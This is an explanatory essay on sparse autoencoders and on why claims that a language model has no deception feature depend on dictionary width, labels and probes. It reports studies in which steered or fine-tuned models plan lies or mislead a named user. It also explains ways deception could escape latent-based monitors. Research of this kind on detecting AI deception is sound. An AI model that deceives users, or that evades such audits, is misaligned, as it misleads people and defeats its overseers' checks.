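# Saying that a model lacks a deception feature when features depend on dictionary size

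## Features, sparse dictionaries and the hope of ruling out deception

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. Researchers who study large language models this way usually try to break the model's internal activity into "features", which are properties of the text, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Examples are "this text is Python code" and "this passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". People who audit models for safety would like to search such a breakdown for features of deception or harmful intent and report when they find none. Such a report is an absence claim, a statement that a model (or a particular breakdown of it) has no feature of a given kind. Absence claims are hard to interpret because the standard tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, produces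 a different set of features depending on how many its user asks for.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model then processes these tokens through an input layer, a series of hidden layers and an output layer. Each hidden layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers usually picture a list of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

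The word "feature" is looser. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda defines it as a property of the input, but he admits that the idea is fuzzy and says that in practice people use the word only for properties the model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards one without committing to it.

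Most work in the field assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Under this assumption, an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. This fits how networks compute, because they mostly add and multiply by matrices, and a later layer can therefore read off a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. The assumption remains a hypothesis, and some features may need more than one dimension.

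If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a space of five dimensions could hold only five features. Elhage and colleagues showed how more can fit, using a small artificial network that had to compress 20 made-up features into five numbers and then rebuild all 20. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store more than five, at first by placing pairs of them in exactly opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only roughly at right angles, is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because few are active at once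 and the network can filter out small amounts of noise.

Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But language is full of rare things. They noted that language models have information about people as little known as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. If superposition occurs in real models, an auditor cannot find the features by examining neurons one at a time, and the model's architecture does not fix how many features there are.

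### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries out of a large stock, and for this reason people also call it a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Write x for the activation at one token. The encoder computes a strength for each entry i:

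fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. Entry i "fires" on x if fᵢ(x) is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the entries that fired, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

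L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The other term adds up the strengths of all the entries that fired, each multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of its direction. It penalizes total activity, which in practice keeps the number of active entries small. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the rebuilt activations unchanged. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. A higher λ gives sparser explanations and larger errors, and Templeton and colleagues say they do not know what the right balance would be. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, but the trade-off remains.

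This loss has no term for meaning or for whether the model uses the direction dᵢ. Because the loss is an average over text, an entry for something that rarely appears can lower it only slightly. If the number of entries is limited, they will probably represent common things.

Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call them "latents". The separate word is useful because a latent is an entry in a dictionary trained with particular settings on particular data, whereas a feature is something the model represents. A latent may correspond to a feature, and sometimes there is good evidence that it does. When Templeton and colleagues forced their Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Each claim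 that a latent corresponds to a feature needs evidence of this sort, and so does each claim that a model lacks a feature because the dictionary has no latent for it.

### Width, live latents and labels

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, which the researcher chooses before training. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. The dictionaries did not capture the rest, which was up to 35% of the variance.

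Some of a dictionary's latents never fire, so its width overstates how many are live, meaning that they fire on a large sample. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens.

| Width | Share of dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The widest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. The relevant size for a claim that a model lacks a feature is the number of live latents.

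Nobody can read through 12 million latents, so researchers have another language model look at the passages on which a latent fires and write a short description. To test the descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus use them to predict when the latent would fire on passages it had not seen. For a few chosen latents, they also had it grade how well the text matched the description when the latent fired. The match was good when the latent fired strongly and worse when it fired weakly. They had more difficulty checking the reverse, which is how reliably the latent fires when a passage matches the description. An auditor who wants to rule something out depends on that reverse check, because a latent labeled "deception" that fires on only some kinds of deception will miss the others.

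Labels can also send a search to the wrong place. In one of the team's case studies, a user asked Claude to forget a word, which the model cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. Among the latents active just before the reply, the one that caught the researchers' attention carried a label about internal conflicts and dilemmas. Forcing it to twice its highest normal value made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. A search of the labels for "lying" would have passed over this latent. (Another latent, for openness and honesty, had the same effect.)

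Instead of going through a list of latents, the team wrote prompts about a topic, looked at which latents fired most strongly, and filtered out those that also fired on unrelated prompts. A finding that "there is no such latent" would normally come from a search like this one, in which the searcher chose where to start and when to stop.

### Enumerative safety

A behavioural test can show that a model deceives, if the test happens to provoke it, but it is much harder to show that a model does not. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the claim that safety researchers would like to make. He notes that machine learning is badly equipped to support it, because the field normally measures average performance over a known range of inputs, while the concern here is the worst case on inputs unlike any seen before. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive,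 Dario Amodei, described the long-run aim of interpretability as a "brain scan" that would very probably detect problems such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Such a scan could clear a model only if its user could trust a negative result.

Elhage and colleagues had already sketched a way to do this. If researchers could identify every feature in a model, they could make statements that begin "for all features" and so say that certain things are not in the model, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. Nanda's glossary calls this idea enumerative safety and describes it as understanding every feature, then checking them all for undesirable behaviour such as deception. None of these writers presented it as close to being achieved. Nanda calls it ambitious, and Olah calls his own version vague and highly speculative.

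Elhage and colleagues also noted in a footnote that a model that represents the world will represent the bad behaviour in it. They therefore suggested trying to show that the features concerned with deception play no part in certain circuits, the parts of the network that compute some features from others, rather than that no such features exist. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, goes much further and calls the strategy doomed from the start. It argues that a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns, and that a system can deceive even if none of its parts is dangerous alone. Consistent with this objection, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They warned against reading much into this,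 since the training text is full of stories about betrayal. By the same reasoning, if a search found no such latents in a similar model, that would be a reason to suspect the search had missed them.

These objections concern what a full list of features would be worth, which is a separate question from whether anyone can have one. We can rule something out by checking a list only if the list is complete, because a missing item may be the one that matters. The list must also be stable, so that another competent team working on the same model would arrive at the same one. Leask and colleagues set a slightly higher standard, calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

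There are some theoretical grounds for hope. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that if a fixed set of sparse underlying features generates the data, and the network preserves the information about them, then the network's activations are a linear mixture of those features. Under further conditions, sparse coding can recover all the original features, though not their order. They assume that such a set exists, an assumption they describe as somewhat controversial and compare to positing a Platonic reality.

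Experiments on artificial data also suggest this. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, in a comment published alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that a sparse autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the ones they had planted in the data. One of their methods for counting the planted features was to compare autoencoders of different sizes, which seemed promising there. Their first results on a small real language model were inconclusive.

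For a large model, the list of features is far from complete. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding the rest with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had. Some researchers have since set more modest goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding in favor of work that it can check against concrete tasks. In another essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he does mention the possibility that large numbers of future AI researchers might inspect every latent in detail, though he would rather have them do other safety work.

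### A list that changes with its length

More computing power would make the list more complete, but it would not by itself make it stable. In the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes, close to the ones for San Francisco. The 1-million dictionary had no counterpart there, and none of its nearest latents seemed related. All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. If the topic had been deception, an auditor with the narrowest dictionary might have reported no deception feature, while a colleague with a wider one might have found several. This is plausible because a narrow dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts, and *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as a low-frequency concept domain. The auditor cannot just take the widest dictionary as the true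 one, because wider dictionaries also replace general latents with several more specific ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of width is pragmatic and depends on the task. "No deception feature" may therefore be true of one dictionary and false of another, and it is unclear which of the two, if either, settles the question for the model.

One response is the perspectival reading, on which claims about features are true or false of the model, but only relative to a vantage point. A vantage point is the full set of choices behind a decomposition: its width, sparsity, training data, layer, architecture and labelling method. On this reading, the two auditors need not contradict each other, and a claim that the model lacks a feature is incomplete if it leaves out the vantage point.

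## What a claim that a feature is absent can deny

Even when the vantage point is stated, it can be unclear what the claim denies. "The model has no deception feature" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others. The differences matter in practice because auditors now use dictionaries on models that people rely on. Anthropic used latents as one of several tools in its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its safety evaluations found a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as that of the model's predecessor. That finding is about the model's behaviour, whereas a statement that a latent is missing is about a dictionary, and inferring behaviour from it takes several further steps, any of which can fail.

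### Five claims

| Name | What it states | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary claim | No latent in this dictionary stands for deception | One such latent |
| Silence claim | The dictionary has such latents, but none fired on these transcripts | One of them firing, or a dictionary without any |
| Readout claim | No linear probe can read deception from the model's activations | A probe that works on new examples |
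| Use claim | The model does not use a representation of deception to produce its behaviour | A change to such a representation that changes the behaviour in the expected way |
| Disposition claim | The model is not disposed to deceive | Realistic situations in which it deceives |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. They collect activations x from deceptive and honest passages and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is above zero for the deceptive passages and below zero for the honest ones. If the probe does well on new passages, the activations contain the information. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if the probe does badly, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. One failed probe therefore does not establish the readout claim.

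The readout claim entails the dictionary claim, and this is the only entailment among the five claims. A latent in a dictionary like the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet fires when wᵢ · x + cᵢ is above zero, which is the same test that a linear probe applies. A latent that fired on deception and on nothing else would therefore be a working probe. So if no linear probe can read deception at a given layer, no dictionary of this type at that layer can have such a latent. Real latents are less reliable, and the entailment weakens accordingly, because a latent that catches half of all deception is a probe that catches only half.

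The silence claim presupposes that the dictionary has deception latents, so it is incompatible with the dictionary claim. Reports can easily blur the two, because "No deception latent fired" is true both when the latents exist but did not fire and when the dictionary has none. An auditor whose dictionary has no such latent will get this result on every transcript, including one in which the model lies throughout. Even when the latents exist, the silence claim covers only the transcripts that the auditor ran.

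### A concept without a latent

The readout claim entails the dictionary claim, but not the reverse. Templeton and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical dictionary that has no latent for New York City, but has one for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together, these two latents specify New York City, as long as "large" excludes Buffalo.

A linear probe could detect New York City from the same activations, so the model fully represents the concept even though the concept has no latent of its own. Suppose each of the two latents has strength 1 when it fires, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. The strengths add up to 2 on a passage about New York City, 1 on a passage about Los Angeles or Albany, and 0 on one about Paris. A probe that adds the activation along both directions and has a threshold of 1.5 will identify New York City every time.

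The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* has a similar example with coloured shapes. A model might represent three colours and three shapes along six directions and combine them as needed. A small dictionary might learn one latent for each direction, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Only the larger dictionary would have a latent for "blue triangle", but the model and its ability to handle blue triangles would be the same in both cases.

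Deception seems a good candidate for a combination of this kind because it has parts: someone conveys something false, knows it is false, and wants someone else to believe it. A dictionary might have latents for each part but none that a labeller would call "deception". Whether models represent deception this way is an empirical question. But an auditor who searches the labels for deception and finds nothing cannot tell this case from one in which the model has no grasp of deception.

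### Information that the model does not use, and use that a probe misses

The readout claim and the use claim are independent. A model's activations can contain information that no later step uses, for instance because it is left over from earlier processing. A model can also use information that a linear probe cannot extract. For example, a model might mark a passage as deceptive when exactly one of two directions is present, and as honest when both or neither are present. No linear probe on those two directions can separate the deceptive cases from the honest ones, but a later layer can, because layers also contain nonlinear steps.

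Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found approximate versions of both mismatches in one small vision model fine-tuned to count black shapes in simple images. To test what the model used, they ran it on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed, then copied activations from one run into the other. In the middle layers, copying the activation at the shared shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes could recover the total count only weakly from such activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

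The experiment undermines an inference that an auditor would be tempted to make in practice, that a poor probe score is a reason to think the model is not relying on the information. It does not refute the stricter claim that completely unreadable information is unused, because the task was a toy one and the information was still weakly readable.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, also found evidence in a language model, in a setting closer to deception. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to judge them incorrectly. They then ranked the 16,384 latents in a dictionary in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the direction of a probe that predicts truth from the model's activations, and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. That is far more than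 chance would produce (less than one), but most of the latents closest to the probe's direction were still not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

They then removed groups of latents and counted how many answers changed. Removing latents from both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, at about 12% against 8.5%. So the latents that ranked high only for the probe had some effect on the answers, but how well a latent lines up with a probe was a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

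Removing the shared latents did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, nearly all the answers that changed went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct. An auditor can therefore find and remove a representation that the model uses, and see the behaviour change, without having found what makes the model answer deceptively.

### Deceiving without a representation of deception

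Even if an auditor could establish the use claim, that no representation of deception contributes to anything the model does, the model might still deceive.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the extreme counterexample of a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive by any outside standard, but they share no internal pattern, so a classifier trained on the table's internals could not learn to detect some deceptive answers from examples of others. They acknowledge that nobody could build such a table at a useful size. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece steps aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice the habit and plan around it, yet the program may have no feature for discovered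 attacks, because it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. The DeepMind researcher's essay makes the same point about goals. Many animals behave as though they were trying to maximize their genetic fitness, but they do so through many separate habits, without representing that goal anywhere.

Smith and colleagues do not think it very plausible that language models work like this chess program in particular. They also note that models in late 2025 mostly had to write out a complicated deceptive plan to carry it out, which gave their deceptions something in common that a monitor could look for. The examples still show that the inference from "no representation" to "no deception" needs an additional premise about how the model works, which a list of features cannot supply.

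A trained reflex can produce the same result much more simply. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. An opossum instinctively responds to threats around it by playing dead. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice falls near the opossum on their scale. Such a model probably needs to represent little more than Alice's name to mislead her every time.

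Whether this model is "disposed to deceive" depends on the definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) defines deception as observable behaviour that could mislead, without reference to beliefs. The model that misinforms Alice deceives by the behavioural definition and probably not by the other two.

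Smith and colleagues reject the view that intention requires an explicit inner representation. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior, so a system can have beliefs and aims that are not explicitly represented inside it. If intention did require an explicit representation, and only intentional deception counted, a model without the representation would be unable to deceive by definition. This would not help an auditor much, because the model could still systematically leave people with false beliefs, even if the auditor could not call that deception.

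### Knowing about deception and intending to deceive

The disposition claim does not entail any of the other four. An honest model has to represent deception to warn a user about a scam, or to continue a scene in which Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful. To write Iago's next line, the model has to track what Iago knows and what he wants Othello to believe. A deception latent that fires on this scene is working correctly, and its firing is no evidence that the model is disposed to mislead the user who asked for it.

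Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet simple questions about itself and found that the latents that fired included some for destructive AI and entrapment. They warned that this did not imply malicious goals, since the model might, for example, use a representation of harmful AI while explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

In their general warning, Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. Their experiments bear mostly on the first two. Latents that respond to passages about secrecy and betrayal are evidence of knowledge. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its highest normal value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user, which is evidence of capability. Neither result shows how often Claude lies without such interference. Since such latents are to be expected in any model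 trained on a wide range of text, they thought the more interesting question was when the latents fire.

An auditor can confirm without a dictionary that a capable model has a concept of deception, because the model can summarize a spy novel, explain how a con trick works and identify which character in a story is lying. If a search then finds no latent for deception, the dictionary probably missed the concept or split it among other latents, or someone labelled the latent as something else. These are facts about the dictionary and the search, so the claim that the dictionary lacks a deception latent may be true and still be almost no evidence about whether the model can be trusted.

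An auditor could reply that the relevant feature is the model's own intention to deceive the person it is talking to, not the general concept of deception. There is no reason to expect every model trained on a wide range of text to have that feature, so its absence would be more informative. But the feature is hard to identify. To show that a latent represents the model's own intent, a researcher would have to show that it fires on transcripts in which the model really intends to deceive, and not on transcripts in which it only describes or acts out deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label this way.

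Smith and colleagues take one of their cases from MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has kept quiet about an incident at the facility. The President arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction in which the agent gives his word that the documents are safe. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and they found that on these prompts it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini when asked to stop role-playing. If a latent fired on this transcript, a researcher could reasonably label it "lying", "playing a liar" or "spy fiction". The latent's failure to fire elsewhere would be reassuring only if "lying" were the right label, and the researcher can't tell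 from the transcript which label is right.

Choosing a narrower target, such as lying, can also leave out part of the danger. Lying requires asserting something false, but a person can also deceive by feinting in football or leaving out a fact. So a dictionary with an excellent latent for lies could miss a model that misleads people using only true statements.

### A latent that the model does not use

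An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a latent as a feature of the model when it reflects only the text on which the dictionary was trained. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives the example of a dictionary trained on the activations of a model playing Civilization and Risk, two strategy games in which players often betray their allies. The dictionary might acquire a latent that fires on strategic deception because instances of deception in these games happen to cluster along one direction. The model itself might have no such feature, and its deceptive moves might come from a more general one, which the essay calls "power dynamics".

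The case is hypothetical, but nothing in a dictionary's training loss rules it out, since the loss doesn't depend on whether the model uses a direction. In a related experiment, reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as latents from the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a clear label and a high score are not enough to show that a latent corresponds to something the model computes.

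This mistake can also give false reassurance. An auditor who finds the "strategic deception" latent will consider the dictionary claim refuted and may use the latent as a monitor. If the model then deceives someone in a business negotiation through the same "power dynamics" feature, but along a direction that the games never produced, the latent will not activate. The auditor's silence claim will be accurate even though the model deceived someone in the transcripts it covers.

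## How dictionary width makes features appear, split and disappear

The dictionary claim is the easiest of the five to check, but whether it is true can depend on the dictionary width chosen before training. A wider dictionary covers rarer concepts, but it can also lose general latents that a narrower one had.

### Rare concepts appear as dictionaries widen

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured the gain in coverage on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for Richard Feynman, for example, they gave the model the words "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They had Claude describe what each one responds to, and a human rater judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the most important thing in any of the descriptions. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists such as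 Richard Feynman" would not count, but one for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. An auditor who followed the same procedure would have reported that no latents existed for the other 40%, even though Claude could list them. Some of those latents may have existed, since the procedure would have counted a latent as missing if it ranked sixth or had a vague description.

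They then looked at which concepts get a latent. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), all with one-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

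1 / (number of live latents)

Suppose a concept appears twice in every 10 million tokens. The rule gives a different answer for the widest dictionary than for the other two:

| Width | Live latents | One over live latents, per 10 million tokens | Latent for the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 10 | Probably not |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 3.7 | Probably not |
| 34 million | 12 million | 0.8 | Probably |

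The second answer is the least certain, because 2 is not far below 3.7 and the real threshold is slightly lower than 3.7. Still, two auditors with the two narrower dictionaries would probably agree that the latent was missing, and we could infer little about the model from their agreement. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in their widest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

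A simple model explains why the common concepts come first. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. Each time it is present, it costs the dictionary 1 in reconstruction error if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Adding the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

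pᵢ (1 − λ)

A dictionary with N latents performs best when it covers the N most common features. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If feature frequencies do too, the rarest feature that the dictionary covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which fits the threshold. Templeton and colleagues also speculated about a link to Zipf's law.

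The same model shows how extra width could be wasted. Some features may need more than one dimension, and a dictionary can use many latents to represent one of them. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, until there were dozens. If a very common feature has this kind of shape, dividing it more finely may reduce the loss more than representing a rare feature would. In one simulation with a single such feature, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. The researchers do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and on some other artificial shapes, extra latents soon stopped helping. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are mildly reassuring, because the threshold fell in step with the increase in live latents, at least for concepts with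 one-word names.

### How common is deception?

The frequency of deception is much harder to measure than that of a chemical element. A passage can describe a con trick without using any word for lying, and "lie" can also mean recline. Templeton and colleagues had the same problem of double meaning with the element lead. An auditor would have to count passages instead of words, and then decide how much of each passage to count. In a 300-token scene in which a character deceives a friend, deception might be present on all 300 tokens or only on the few where the character makes the false statement. The two counts could differ by a factor of 100, whereas the thresholds of the narrowest and widest Claude dictionaries differ by a factor of 12. The counting method could therefore determine whether the rule predicts a latent in all three dictionaries or in none.

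Deception in general is a common subject in fiction, news and court reports, so on most ways of counting, the rule predicts that even a fairly narrow dictionary will have some latent for it. Templeton and colleagues made Claude plan a lie using a secrecy latent from their narrowest dictionary. If a dictionary of that size seems to have no latent related to deception, the rarity of the subject is unlikely to be the reason.

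An auditor usually wants to know about something narrower, such as an AI system telling its user that it has finished a task when it has not. This is much rarer in ordinary text, and a dictionary's training text may contain hardly any of it. If it appears once in a billion tokens, we should not expect any of the three dictionaries to have a latent for it. The more exactly the auditor specifies the behaviour, the wider the dictionary has to be before a missing latent is surprising.

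### General latents split into specific ones

Latents also disappear as width grows through feature splitting, in which several latents replace one. Leask and colleagues recount an early example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, which fired on letters, on digits, and on stretches that encoded ordinary characters. In the Claude dictionaries, one latent for San Francisco became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the widest.

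In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries on OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. The dictionary with 768 latents had one for weekdays, while the one with 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and the other days, along with a few that covered several days. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions, so each day's latent still carried the information that its word was a weekday.

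Someone looking for weekdays in the wider dictionary can recognize the seven latents as a set because everyone knows the days of the week. Deception has no such list, so an auditor who finds latents for forged signatures, bluffing at poker and affairs might not recognize that they split from one general latent, and has no way of knowing how many others belong with them.

### Stitching dictionaries together

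To find out how much of a wider dictionary is new and how much is a finer version of what was there before, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another, which they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each latent in a wider dictionary, with direction dᵢ, they looked for the most similar direction eⱼ in a narrower one:

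sᵢ = max over j of (dᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

A latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower dictionary is 1 if one of them has exactly the same direction, and near 0 if all of them are roughly at right angles to it. For GPT-2, a latent counted as "novel" if this similarity was 0.7 or less, and as a "reconstruction latent" if it was higher. For Gemma, the cut-off was 0.4.

They then inserted each of the 1,536 latents of one GPT-2 dictionary, one at a time, into the dictionary with 768. If a latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks, the reconstruction error should fall. If the information is already there, the dictionary now counts it twice, and the error should rise. Bussmann and Leask give the results:

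| Type of latent | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fired on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latent in the narrower dictionary was for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowered the error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other, so most of the difference between widths did not come from variation between training runs.

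Bussmann and Leask call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and nearly a third of the latents above it improved the reconstruction anyway. So we shouldn't take 657 as an exact count of what the narrower dictionary had missed. But that dictionary had clearly missed a lot, and doubling the width once was enough to reveal it.

Leask and colleagues found that the reconstruction latents, by contrast, could replace similar latents in the narrower dictionary, which mainly reduced the number of latents that fired on each token. Some reconstruction latents were more specific versions of a single latent from the narrower dictionary, as in the base64 case. Others resembled several of its latents at once, as though the wider dictionary had merged them.

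### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues tested this idea with a meta-dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another dictionary's latents instead of on a model's activations. It approximates each latent's direction using a few "meta-latents". They trained a meta-dictionary with 2,304 meta-latents on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. About four meta-latents were active for each latent.

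The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. To test whether such breakdowns made sense more generally, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with a width of 3,072. So a narrow dictionary tends to use several latents that fire together where the wide one uses a single latent.

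The meta-dictionary explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein latent was not a sum of scientist, Germany and the other parts. The study also covered only two small models and no dictionary with millions of latents. It shows that many latents in wide dictionaries can be partly decomposed, but not whether the model itself uses Einstein as a unit or uses the parts.

### Why sparsity favours combinations

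The earlier example of the coloured shapes shows why training produces such latents. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is then the blue direction plus the square direction.

A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds this perfectly with two active latents of strength 1. Its sparsity penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, also rebuilds it perfectly, but with one active latent. The direction of that latent has length √2, so the penalty is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Both have zero reconstruction error, and the second has a lower loss on every input. (If the penalty simply counted active latents, the difference would be larger, at one against two.)

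An encoder can implement the combined latents easily. If b and s are the amounts of blue and square in the activation, the blue-square latent can have the strength

f = ReLU(b + s − 1)

This is 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle or a red square.

A larger dictionary would not bring the general latents back. In a dictionary with room for fifteen latents, nine combined latents already represent every coloured shape at the lowest loss, so a separate latent for "blue" would either stay dead or come to represent some other concept.

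### Three acts in three settings

The same example works with three acts (deceiving, persuading and informing) in place of the shapes and three settings (a courtroom, a business negotiation and a marriage) in place of the colours. If the model again has one direction for each act and one for each setting, and adds them together, a narrow dictionary learns six latents. One of them fires whenever someone deceives, whatever the setting.

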